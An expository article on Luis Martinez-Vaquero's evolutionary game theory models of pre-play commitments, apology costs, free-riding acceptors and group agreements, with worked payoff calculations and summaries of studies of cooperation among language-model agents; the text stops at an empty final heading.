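# Luis A. Martinez-Vaquero's evolutionary game models of commitments, and his co-authors' models of AI races

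## Who Martinez-Vaquero is and how his models work

Luis A. Martinez-Vaquero is an evolutionary game theorist at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. It grew out of biology and economics, and its long-standing puzzle is why anyone cooperates, giving something up to help others when they could accept help and give nothing back.

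Much of Martinez-Vaquero's work is about commitments, which in his models are agreements to cooperate that players make before they play. A player who agrees and then defects is penalized. Arranging an agreement lowers a player's payoff, so some players keep every agreement but leave the arranging to others. Other players agree and then cheat, and honest players make mistakes. With The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and others, Martinez-Vaquero worked out when cooperation survives despite these problems. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts also applied evolutionary game theory to races between developers of advanced AI, working with Francisco Santos but not with Martinez-Vaquero.

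### From galaxies to games

Martinez-Vaquero started in cosmology at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. In *Constrained simulations of the local universe*, Martinez-Vaquero, Yepes and Hoffman (2007) simulated the region around our galaxy to test a claim that the motions of nearby galaxies do not fit the standard account of gravity and dark matter. They found that the standard account predicts this apparent misfit if one counts only the pull of nearby galaxies. In a sequel with the same main title, Martinez-Vaquero, Yepes and colleagues (2009) argued that the unusually calm motion of those galaxies is not a sign of dark energy. The sequel's acknowledgements mention a PhD fellowship from the regional government of Madrid.

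By 2012 he was at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, working on game theory. In *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) let simple strategies for repeated games invade one another. They found that the greediest strategies never last, because they eliminate the strategies they exploit and are then replaced by less greedy ones. He and José Cuesta also modelled how intolerance spreads under economic stress when people judge one another by reputation. He returned to intolerance alone in a 2023 paper on inequality as one of its causes.

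The commitment papers came out of his time in Brussels with Lenaerts, who worked at both the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Around the same time, he the studied memory-n strategies, which base each move on the last n rounds, in a 2017 paper with Christian Hilbe and others. Hilbe returned to these strategies with Glynatsi, Akin and others in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), which describes some that sustain full cooperation even against opponents who remember more. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Martinez-Vaquero, Pereira, Lenaerts and Han also argued that agents who show guilt can keep cooperation stable.

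He then moved to the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's National Research Council, where he worked with Vito Trianni. *Evolutionary dynamics of organised crime and terrorist networks* (Martinez-Vaquero, Dolci and Trianni, 2019) models competition between honest citizens, organised criminals and lone offenders. In the model, a criminal organisation can end up policing the lone offenders where the state is weak.

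The research portal of Consorcio Madroño, a consortium of universities in Madrid, lists Martinez-Vaquero as a participant in two national projects. One, on chaos and complex systems, ran from September 2022 to August 2025. The other, on networks in social, agricultural and biomedical systems, runs until August 2028.

The same portal, which the consortium last updated on 21 October 2026, lists no paper of his on AI races, but one may exist, since the list also lacks the 2007, 2009 and 2012 papers above. Most of the listed work that relates to AI is about guilt and apology, and he and his co-authors presented some of it at AI conferences as a design question for artificial agents. DEFE's *Study of the emergence of cooperation*, a page from his university that describes his research lines, mentions robot swarms and groups that mix humans with machines, but not AI races. The link between his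 subject and AI safety comes from his co-authors' work. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) lists AI safety among the problems to which the commitment results apply.

### A game with agreements

The commitment models start from the donation game, a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. Defecting saves a player c whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect. Each then earns nothing, although each would have earned b − c if both had cooperated.

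In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), Han, Pereira and colleagues added a stage before the game, in which a player may offer the partner an agreement to cooperate and pay a set-up cost ε to arrange it. If the partner accepts and then defects, the partner owes the proposer compensation δ. If the partner refuses, the two do not play and both earn zero. Martinez-Vaquero did not co-write this paper, but his later models extend the one it describes.

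The population contains five strategies. A proposer offers an agreement, gives up some of its payoff to arrange it, and cooperates. A plain cooperator always cooperates and accepts any agreement offered. An acceptor, which Han and colleagues call a commitment free-rider, cooperates under an agreement someone else has arranged and defects otherwise. A fake committer accepts agreements but defects anyway. A non-committer refuses all agreements and always defects.

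Take b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4. A fake committer who meets a proposer gains 2 from the proposer's cooperation and pays 4 in compensation, which leaves −2. The cheated proposer pays 0.25 for the agreement and 1 for cooperating, then collects 4, and so ends up with 2.75. An acceptor who keeps the agreement earns 2 − 1 = 1, while the proposer on the other side earns only 0.75. When two proposers meet, one of them pays the set-up cost, and since it is each one's turn half the time, they average 0.875. The full set of payoffs to the row player is:

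| Row player | meets proposer | meets cooperator | meets acceptor | meets fake committer | meets non-committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Acceptor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-committer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, cheating a proposer leads to a very low payoff. The problem, shown in the acceptor's row, is that a player who accepts agreements and honors them, but never pays to arrange one, earns more than the proposer.

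### From payoffs to a population

A payoff table does not yet tell which strategy spreads. For that, Han and colleagues follow a population of N players. Suppose k of them use strategy A and the rest use B. Each player meets everyone else, and the average payoff over those meetings is that player's success. Write π(A,B) for what an A player earns against a B player. Then an A player averages

[(k − 1)π(A,A) + (N − k)π(A,B)] / (N − 1),

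and a B player averages

[kπ(B,A) + (N − k − 1)π(B,B)] / (N − 1).

A player then compares its average payoff with that of another player, picked at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's average payoff minus its own. The number β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the payoffs. Han and colleagues use β = 0.1, at which a payoff advantage of one point raises the probability to only about 52.5%. Selection therefore favors better strategies weakly, and a worse strategy can spread widely by chance.

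If players only copied each other, they would all end up playing the same strategy, and the population would stop changing. The model therefore lets a player occasionally switch strategies at random. Han and colleagues assume these mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. Under this assumption, which is the model's main simplification, the population never contains more than two strategies at once, and evolution becomes a series of jumps from one uniform population to another.

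The chance of a jump is the fixation probability, the probability that a single A player ends up converting a population of B. With Δ(k) now standing for A's average payoff minus B's when there are k A players, it is

ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−β(Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(i)))],

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N − 1. If payoffs make no difference, this comes to 1/N, which is the benchmark. For one proposer among 99 non-committers, with the payoffs in the table and β = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.3%, against a benchmark of 1%. The reverse, one non-committer taking over a population of proposers, has a probability of about 0.03%. Neither happens often on a single try, but one is some 73 times as likely as the other, and over a long run of tries that settles the matter.

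Doing the same for every pair of strategies gives a table of jump probabilities, which defines a Markov chain. The chain's stationary distribution is the share of time that the population spends in each strategy over the long run. When Han and colleagues report that proposers "dominate", they mean that this share is large for proposers, not that proposers win permanently.

There is also a shortcut that needs no computer. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a single A player is likelier to take over a population of B than the reverse. In a large population this holds whenever

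π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,B) + π(B,A).

The test gives equal weight to how a strategy does against its own kind and against its rival, because an invader has to pass through a stage when it is rare and then one when it is common.

Assuming that mutations are very rare makes the method miss some outcomes in some games. In their 2012 study of repeated games, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues calculated fixation probabilities and also ran simulations that let strategies coexist. In the Snowdrift game, where the best reply to a partner is often to do the opposite, the simulations produced lasting mixtures of strategies that the fixation analysis missed. In the other games, the main features agreed, including the success of moderate strategies in the prisoner's dilemma when the temptation to defect was not too high.

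### What an agreement may cost

Applied to the agreement game, the risk-dominance test produces two conditions. Against acceptors, proposers need

(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > b − c,

which comes down to ε < 2(b − c)/3. Against fake committers the same steps give δ > c + 3ε/4. (Non-committers are the easiest to beat, since they earn nothing from proposers or from each other; there ε need only stay below 2(b − c).) With b = 2 and c = 1, an agreement must cost less than about 0.67 to arrange, and at ε = 0.25 the compensation must exceed about 1.19. The example clears both with room to spare.

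The set-up cost matters more than the compensation. Han and colleagues found that once the compensation passes its threshold, raising it further hardly changes how often proposers prevail. But as the set-up cost nears its limit, acceptors become more common, and then non-committers do too. Raising the compensation doesn't hold back acceptors, because they never break an agreement and so never pay it.

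Plain cooperators cause a different problem because they accept every agreement but pay for none. They therefore do better than proposers and can replace them. With the example's numbers, this is about six times as likely as proposers replacing cooperators. Any of the defecting strategies can then easily replace the cooperators, and proposers in turn replace the defectors. The population keeps repeating this cycle, but it spends most of its time at the proposer stage when agreements cost little.

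As one remedy for the free-riding, Han and colleagues let proposers ask the partner to split the set-up cost and refuse to play with anyone who would not. The limit on ε then triples from 2(b − c)/3 to 2(b − c), and a smaller compensation suffices. When the set-up cost is very small, however, proposers who pay all of it do slightly better, because some partners turn down an agreement if asked to share the cost.

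They also compared agreements with costly punishment, in which a player pays to penalise a defector without a prior agreement. When the set-up cost of an agreement is low, punishment needs a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements do with a far smaller one. When the set-up cost is high, punishment works better because it also penalises free-riders, which an agreement cannot do. Both mechanisms are stylised and the parameter values were chosen for the model, so the figure of 14 is little guide to real fines. The difference in who can be penalised is more general. An agreement penalises only players who signed it and then broke its terms, so the penalty cannot be used against cooperators who kept to them.

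All this assumes that someone makes the cheat pay. Han and colleagues considered the case where a proposer collects the compensation only with probability p, and noted that the conditions then apply to p × δ instead of δ. In the example, a compensation of 4 would still be enough if proposers collected it three times in ten. This accounts for unreliable enforcement, but not for who enforces or where the money goes. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) points out that the existing models, including one Martinez-Vaquero published in 2015, assume that an institution passes the payment from the cheat to the wronged partner, and argues that this left other ways of securing compliance unexamined.

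The players in the 2013 model also meet only once, so they have no future interactions with a partner to lose. They never break an agreement by accident, because they always do what they intend.

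## Agreements between two players: apologies for mistakes, and partners who do not pay

Most agreements cover repeated interactions, in which someone will eventually make a mistake. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) extends the one-shot model to a repeated donation game with such mistakes.

### Agreements over many rounds

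After each round the game continues with a probability of 0.9, so a pair plays ten rounds on average. At the start, either player may offer an agreement to cooperate in every round. The proposer pays the set-up cost only once. If a player defects, the agreement ends and the defector owes the partner compensation. The standard settings are the same as in the one-shot example: 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4.

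The new ingredient is noise, written α, which is the probability that a player does the opposite of what it intended. An agreement between two honest players survives a round only if neither slips, which has a probability of (1 − α)². The expected number of rounds under the agreement is therefore

1 / [1 − 0.9(1 − α)²].

The agreement lasts about 8.5 of the ten rounds at α = 0.01, and about 3.7 at α = 0.1. So with 10% noise, two players who both intend to cooperate throughout spend more than six rounds without an agreement.

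Depending on their strategy, players in those rounds can always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite of it. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also compared versions of the game in which players stop playing, either when a partner refuses an agreement or when a player breaks one.

The most successful players kept the agreement while it lasted and defected in every round after it broke. When players always keep playing after the agreement breaks, this strategy makes up 28% of the stationary distribution at α = 0.001 and 38% at α = 0.1, according to Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' supplement, which lists every strategy. When players always stop, honest proposers fall from 36% to 11% over the same range. Players who could choose whether to stop also did best by continuing to play and, in most cases, defecting.

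Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. That word may not fully describe the behavior, because in the version where the game continues after a refusal, the same part of the strategy also governs play against partners who refused an agreement, and defecting against them is self-protection. But the same strategy also leads in the version where a refusal ends the game, so self-protection against refusers can't be the whole explanation. In the repeated game without agreements, by contrast, tit-for-tat does best as long as noise is low.

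Revenge doesn't reduce cooperation overall. Cooperation is highest, at about 60%, when players always keep playing, and the other 40% is defection. The versions in which players stop can show less defection, but only because many rounds are never played.

### What an apology must cost

Ending an agreement over one mistake wastes the remaining rounds. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore let a player who has defected pay the partner an apology cost γ. The partner then always forgives, and the agreement continues. A defector who doesn't apologize owes compensation as before.

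An honest player pays γ only after a mistake, while a player who means to defect pays it in nearly every round. Each defection saves c, so if γ is below c, a player gains by defecting and apologising in every round.

The risk-dominance test makes this exact. Leave out noise and suppose that everyone apologises. An honest proposer earns b − c − ε/2 against another honest proposer. Against a defecting proposer it earns γ − c − ε/2, and the defecting proposer earns b − γ − ε/2. When two defecting proposers meet, their apologies cancel and each earns −ε/2. Honest proposers are then risk-dominant if

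(b − c − ε/2) + (γ − c − ε/2) > −ε/2 + (b − γ − ε/2),

which reduces to γ > c. (The published text has +γ instead of −γ in the defecting proposer's payoff against an honest one. With a plus sign the condition could never hold, so this must be a misprint.)

Defecting acceptors, the fake committers of the one-shot model, are slightly harder to keep out because they never pay the set-up cost. They earn b − γ against an honest proposer and nothing against each other, so the condition becomes

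(b − c − ε/2) + (γ − c − ε) > b − γ,

or γ > c + 3ε/4, which is about 1.19 with the standard settings. This is the minimum that the one-shot model gave for compensation, as it should be, since in a single round an apology and compensation are the same payment. However, the formula sets ε against the payoffs of one round, although a proposer pays it once for the whole game. Over ten rounds the threshold falls to about 1.02, so for long agreements c alone is a good guide.

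The full calculation, which includes noise, gives the same result. When γ is below c, players who defect and apologise every time take over, and there is less cooperation than if nobody could apologise. When γ is above c, honest proposers who apologise for their mistakes become the most common players, and at α = 0.1 there is much more cooperation than without apologies.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology sincere if it costs more than c and less than the compensation δ. Honest apologisers peak in that range but can stay ahead beyond it. With players who always play on and α = 0.1, they stay ahead until the apology's cost γ reaches about 7, well above the compensation of 4, and then revenge becomes the better choice again. A player who has made a mistake can reasonably pay more for an apology than for a broken agreement, because the apology also keeps the agreement going for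 the remaining rounds.

Free apologies, which amount to forgiving without an apology, help only when cooperation is very productive. In the version where players always keep playing, forgiving players did better only when the benefit of cooperation, b, was at least about three times its cost, c.

So far, γ has been the same for everyone. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose how much to pay for an apology and how much to demand before forgiving. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly, and successful players paid amounts in the same range as before. With more noise, the population settled on a narrower range of amounts. Apology mattered less when b was only slightly larger than c, because players then had less to gain from keeping an agreement.

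### Apologies between people

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) made a similar argument earlier in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*. In their model, an honest apology has to cost more than an exploiter gains from one act of exploitation, or exploiters would apologize too. It also has to cost less than future cooperation is worth, or honest offenders would not apologize. With b = 2, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance of another round, the cost must be between 2 and 9. Their lower limit is above c because they compare the apology's cost with the exploiter's whole gain, not only with what it saves by defecting.

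They then tested whether people judge an apology by the money or effort the apologiser puts into it. In the first experiment, 60 students imagined a friend who had borrowed their dictionary and returned it too late for their homework. The students found the friend's apology more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch. A lunch also benefits the victim, so in a second experiment with 77 students the friend only went to some trouble, such as changing a flight to apologise sooner. The students again found the apology more sincere when the friend did this.

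In the third experiment, which involved real money, Ohtsubo and Watanabe told 42 students that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left them 200. Every student then received the same short apology, but half of them believed that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it. Of the 21 students who believed the apology was free, 7 sent a complaint, compared with 1 of the 21 who believed the partner had paid.

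This supports the idea that cost makes an apology believable, though the groups were small and the students did not play again with the same partner. Ohtsubo and Watanabe also compared only free apologies with costly ones, so their results cannot show where a threshold lies. The 2015 model depends on forgiveness, and Ohtsubo and Higuchi found in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness* that cost has a weaker link to forgiveness than to perceived sincerity.

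Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite experiments of this kind as showing that apologies promote cooperation only if they cost enough. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) studied pairs in a prisoner's dilemma after one side had broken off cooperation. Apologies and simple explanations helped somewhat, and material amends helped significantly more. Ohtsubo and Watanabe compared this with two other experiments on repeated games. One found that free apologies did little, while the other found that they helped and that the level of the cost made no significant difference.

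Apologies that take little from the apologizer sometimes work, perhaps partly because people have some ability to tell whether an apology is sincere. In the 2015 model, a false apology always succeeds. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, built a separate evolutionary model in which false apologies can fail. They found that guilty apology is more likely to evolve when guilt is hard to fake, when the same players interact for a long time, and when apologizing reduces the apologizer's payoff by a small or moderate amount.

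### Apologies between language models

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested apologies between AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma. It used four language models, each paired only with a copy of itself. The agents did not play the first round but were told how it had ended. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and chose its next move. In 8,160 of the 8,640 games, agents could apologise but not offer compensation. In the other 480, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points.

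Free apologies poorly predicted what the agents did next. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. Mistral Large 3 cooperated in about 48% of the games in which it apologised for such a defection. It also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 of those games where the agents knew only the latest outcome, both agents apologised and then defected.

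The models differed even more when compensation was available. The table covers 30 games per model, all following a one-sided defection by the agent that apologised. The last four columns count only the games in which that agent paid compensation.

| Model | Games with compensation | Mean points paid | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
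| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Both agents cooperated in all 8 games in which Gemini paid compensation, but in only 4 of the 22 in which it apologised without paying. Claude's games showed the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation in 3 of the 14 games with compensation and 9 of the 16 without. Because the agents chose whether to pay, neither comparison shows that payment caused the difference.

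Two rules of the 2015 model did not hold for some of the language models. In the 2015 model, a partner always forgives after an apology, but Mistral's partners almost never returned to cooperation. An honest player in that model also goes back to cooperating after it has paid, apart from further mistakes, but Claude defected in nearly two thirds of the games in which it had paid. However, the study does not test the threshold γ > c. False apologies fail in the evolutionary model because a player who keeps defecting has to keep paying, but these agents made only one more move.

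### Partners who never pay

Apologies deal with mistakes, but not with honest acceptors, who never pay the cost of setting up an agreement. In the one-shot model, these acceptors seem only to burden proposers, but the method used to analyse the model could not show the two coexisting.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that allows lasting mixtures of strategies. They put 10 invaders into a population of 1,000 and ran the simulation at least 100 times for each combination. Whenever a stable mixture emerged, they added it to the list of populations to test against invasion by other strategies.

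They compared two rules for paying the set-up cost. The proposer either pays only once it knows that the partner will accept, or pays beforehand and loses the money if the partner refuses. Lawyers' fees could fall under either rule, depending on whether the two sides check each other's interest before hiring anyone. Players without an agreement still play the game, and the strategies that matter here then defect.

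In one-shot games, both rules led to a stable mixture of honest proposers and acceptors. A rare acceptor earns more than the proposers around it, but when two acceptors meet, neither offers an agreement, so they earn nothing. This happens more often as acceptors become more common, until they earn no more than proposers.

The shares follow from setting the two average payoffs equal. Let x be the proposers' share. An acceptor earns b − c when it meets a proposer and nothing otherwise, which averages x(b − c). Under advance payment, a proposer always earns b − c − ε, so x = 1 − ε/(b − c), or 75% with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.25. If proposers pay only after acceptance, two proposers who meet share the cost, and the same steps give

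x = 1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2),

or about 86%. Cooperation fails only when two acceptors meet, which in these mixtures happens in about 6% and 2% of encounters.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the acceptors to test whether they mattered. Without them, proposers who paid only after acceptance took over the whole population, so the acceptors had only lowered cooperation slightly. When proposers paid in advance, non-committers took over instead.

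The arithmetic of an invasion explains the difference. Take a population made up only of acceptors and non-committers, with acceptors forming a share y. Nobody offers an agreement, so everybody defects and earns nothing. A few proposers now arrive. If they pay in advance, each one earns b − c − ε against an acceptor and −ε against a non-committer, or y(b − c) − ε on average. This is positive only if

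y > ε/(b − c),

which is 25% here. With fewer acceptors than that, proposers lose too much on offers that their partners refuse. Acceptors can reach this share by chance, because as long as there are no proposers they earn exactly what non-committers earn and nothing holds them back. Without acceptors, the first proposers meet almost nobody who will agree, and they die out. If proposers pay only after acceptance, refusals cost them nothing and they don't need acceptors to get started.

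Acceptors therefore help when proposers must pay before knowing their partner's intentions. One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly reverses this, stating that acceptors help when intentions are known beforehand, but the results and the abstract are clear.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found no lasting mixtures of proposers and acceptors in repeated games, probably because acceptors have so little advantage over proposers who pay the cost only once in ten rounds. With payoffs from ten rounds, the formulas above give a mixture with only 1% to 3% acceptors, few enough to vanish by chance. In repeated games, proposers can hold off non-committers by themselves even when they pay in advance, and in most cases they do better without acceptors. The exception is advance payment with a lot of noise, where the population is as likely to end up with non-committers as with proposers, even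 without acceptors.

Acceptors do the most damage when apologies are cheap. In the 2015 paper, both proposers and acceptors exploited apologies that cost less than c. With the newer method, defecting acceptors take over, apologising after every defection. The two studies also differ in population size and in how players copy each other, so one cannot attribute the change to mixtures alone. But it fits the thresholds derived earlier, because a cheat who lets others arrange the agreement has no set-up cost to recover, so deterring them takes a slightly more expensive apology.

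## Cooperation in groups: central organisers and signals

Letting others pay for an agreement is a bigger problem in groups, where one player's payment can benefit everyone. The usual model of group cooperation is the public goods game. Each of N players either keeps an amount c or contributes it. The total contributed is multiplied by r and shared equally among all N players, whether they contributed or not. With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, a contribution returns only 0.6 to the player who makes it, so each player does better by keeping the money. But each player gains 2 if all five contribute, and nothing if nobody does.

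### Who pays for a group agreement

In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts let players arrange an agreement before a public goods game. Proposers share the set-up cost ε and ask the rest of the group to commit. They contribute only if the number of players who have agreed, themselves included, reaches the participation level F. Many treaties set such a level. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed 11, and a convention protecting the north-east Atlantic needed all the negotiating parties to ratify it.

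In this model, proposers do best with a higher participation level when the cost of arranging agreements is high or r is low. If an agreement covers several rounds, they must also decide whether to continue after some members have defected. With r = 3 and ε = 0.25, proposers can accept fewer contributors than they first required if the agreement lasts under ten rounds, but must keep to the original number if it lasts more than about 40.

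Proposers never fully take over because plain cooperators, who contribute nothing towards ε, start the same cycle of cooperators, defectors and proposers as in the two-player game.

*Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017), which Martinez-Vaquero co-wrote, replaces the proposers with a central organiser. The organiser invites everyone, and those who join share ε equally. If at least F players join, the agreement takes effect, and any member who then defects pays a fine δ, which the other players do not receive. If fewer join, the group plays the ordinary game.

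The main comparison uses groups of five from a population of 100, with r = 3, ε = 0.5, δ = 4 and F = 4. Under the central organiser, committed cooperators make up 97% of the stationary distribution. These players join, contribute if the agreement takes effect, and defect if it does not. In the model with personal proposers, proposers make up 42%, plain cooperators 13% and various defectors 45%.

The improvement with an organiser comes from the rule that nobody can be a member without paying. The cost of agreements doesn't change. Han and colleagues assumed the same ε in both models, and in a group where everyone takes part, each player pays 0.1 with or without the organiser.

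Some of the gap may also come from which strategies each model includes. The personal model includes plain cooperators, but the central model leaves out their closest equivalent, players who join and would contribute even without an agreement. Han and colleagues left them out because they do worse than committed cooperators when no agreement forms. But in a population of committed cooperators, an agreement always forms, so both types earn the same and the omitted type can spread by chance. Defectors who refuse to join could then exploit it. Including this type would probably lower the 97%.

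### How many members must join

The risk-dominance test also works for groups of N players. It compares the total that strategy A earns across groups with 1, 2, …, N players using A to the total that strategy B earns across groups with 0, 1, …, N − 1 players using A.

Take fake committers first, who join and then defect. In a group with k committed cooperators and N − k fake committers, a committed cooperator earns rkc/N − c − ε/N, while a fake committer earns rkc/N − ε/N − δ. In the totals the set-up cost cancels, which leaves

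δ ≥ (N − r)c/N.

With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the fine must be at least 0.4, so a fine of 4 is ten times the minimum. With personal proposers and ε = 0.5, a compensation of only about 0.3 would be enough, because the honest players receive it.

Outright refusers, who never join and always defect, can't be fined. They still receive their share of what the members produce. When k players join and k is at least F, a committed cooperator earns rkc/N − c − ε/k and a refuser earns rkc/N. When fewer join, both earn nothing. The totals then give

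rc − (N − F + 1)c ≥ ε(1/F + … + 1/N).

At F = 4 this becomes 1 ≥ 0.45ε, so the set-up cost can be as high as about 2.2. At F = 5 it can be as high as 10. At F = 3 the left side is zero, so the condition fails for any positive cost. (The model also has refusers who contribute only when there is an agreement, and others who contribute only when there is none. At F = 4 committed cooperators can hold off both up to a cost of about 4.4, so the outright refusers set the limit.)

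The paper's simulations mostly fit these conditions. At F = 5, committed cooperators reach 100%. At F = 1 or 2, defection prevails, and the central organiser does worse than personal proposers. But at F = 3, committed cooperators are still the most common type, and they reach 100% when players strongly favour copying whoever earns more. Han and colleagues say this agrees with their analysis, which requires F to be at least (N + 1)/2, or 3. That requirement is necessary but not sufficient, and the condition against outright refusers is still not met at F = 3.

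An indirect route can explain the result. Outright refusers earn exactly as much as refusers who would contribute under an agreement, since neither type ever forms an agreement. The population can therefore drift from the first type to the second. Committed cooperators replace the second type easily, so they can succeed overall even if they fail the test against one rival.

Another problem with participation levels below the full group is that refusers gain while they are rare. At F = 4, a single refuser in a group with four members earns 2.4, while a member of a full group earns 1.9. Refusers lose only when they become common enough to stop agreements from forming. For a large population, setting the average payoffs of refusers and committed cooperators equal gives a lasting mixture with about 91% committed cooperators at F = 4 and about 58% at F = 3. The 2017 analysis assumes very rare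 mutations, so it cannot show these mixtures. Only F = 5 removes the gain from refusing, but it also lets one refuser block the agreement for everybody.

The paper also concludes that a central organiser improves social welfare. It uses the share of committed cooperators as a measure of welfare, which it doesn't calculate separately. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had calculated welfare for their own model by weighting each population's payoff by its share of the stationary distribution. Their method, applied to the main comparison, gives about 1.84 per player under the central organiser and 1.06 under personal proposers, out of a possible 2. This supports the conclusion, provided that ε covers all the organiser's costs. Han and colleagues left the costs of police, courts and other administration to future work.

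### Who makes the cheat pay?

All these models assume that a player who owes a fine or compensation pays it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts cite a public goods experiment in which binding agreements led to high contributions, but defection was widespread when nothing enforced the agreement. In another experiment they cite, players paid a deposit and got it back only if they contributed. This worked when the deposit was large enough.

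Han returned to two players in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*. An institution has a budget of u per player to reward members who keep an agreement or punish those who break it. The two members share a joining cost ε. For either method to deter fake committers, u must be at least c, the cost of cooperating.

With enough money, rewards work better than punishment because they give people who refuse to join a reason to join, while punishment never reaches them. Two members who keep their agreement each earn b − c − ε/2, plus u if the institution rewards them. When a member meets a refuser, both earn nothing. Members are therefore risk-dominant over refusers only if ε < 2(b − c) under punishment, or ε < 2(b − c + u) under reward. With b = 2, c = 1 and u = 2, these limits are 2 and 6.

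Han also considered paying people to join. As the joining cost rises, the institution should spend a larger share of its budget on these payments, even though this leaves less for enforcing the agreement. If it spends too much on them, fake committers take over. Occasional mistakes about whether to join help slightly because they leave some players without an agreement. In those cases, committed cooperators do better than players who contribute even without an agreement, which stops these unconditional contributors from spreading by chance.

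This only partly answers the objection, because it replaces the assumption that cheats pay with the assumption that a funded institution can see who cheated. Han acknowledges that deciding who funds the institution is itself a social dilemma. The comparison also assumes that rewards and punishments are equally cost-efficient, although rewards become expensive when most people comply.

The joining cost could in principle fund the rewards. With u = 2, each member would pay 2 on joining and get 2 back after cooperating, so the payment would work as a deposit. The total joining cost of 4 is below the limit of 6, so the scheme passes the test. Nobody would have to collect money from a cheat afterwards, but someone would still have to hold the deposits and judge who kept the agreement.

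### Contracts and mediators for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among AI agents in *CoopEval*. They used six language models released in 2024 and 2025 and told each to maximise its own points. The four games included a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with r = 1.5. Without a mechanism to sustain cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected.

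Two of the mechanisms resemble the agreements above. With contracts, agents propose payments that depend on what each player does, vote on the proposals, and play under the winning contract if everyone accepts it. With mediation, they vote on a third party that will choose moves for those who delegate to it. One possible mediator cooperates only if everyone has delegated, like a central organiser with F = N. The other two mechanisms are repetition, where agents play with the same partners again, and reputation, where they meet new partners and see records of those partners' past play.

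The first two columns of results use a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. "After selection" means after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation. In the public goods game, the payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | After selection | Public goods game |
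|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.017 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – | 1.086 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | – | 1.051 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.166 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.237 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.438 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, by a wide margin in the public goods game. However, the experiment enforced every contract automatically and charged nothing for arranging one, so it avoided the two difficulties the evolutionary models study. The gains were uneven. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, while a small Qwen model averaged 1.78. Both figures varied widely between runs.

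Repeated interaction works without enforceable payments, and after selection it did almost as well as contracts. This suggests that enforcement matters less once selection has removed the weaker players, at least among agents who keep meeting. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that other implementations of the same mechanisms could rank differently.

Reputation did worst, and it did even worse when agents had more of the history. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

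### Signals instead of agreements

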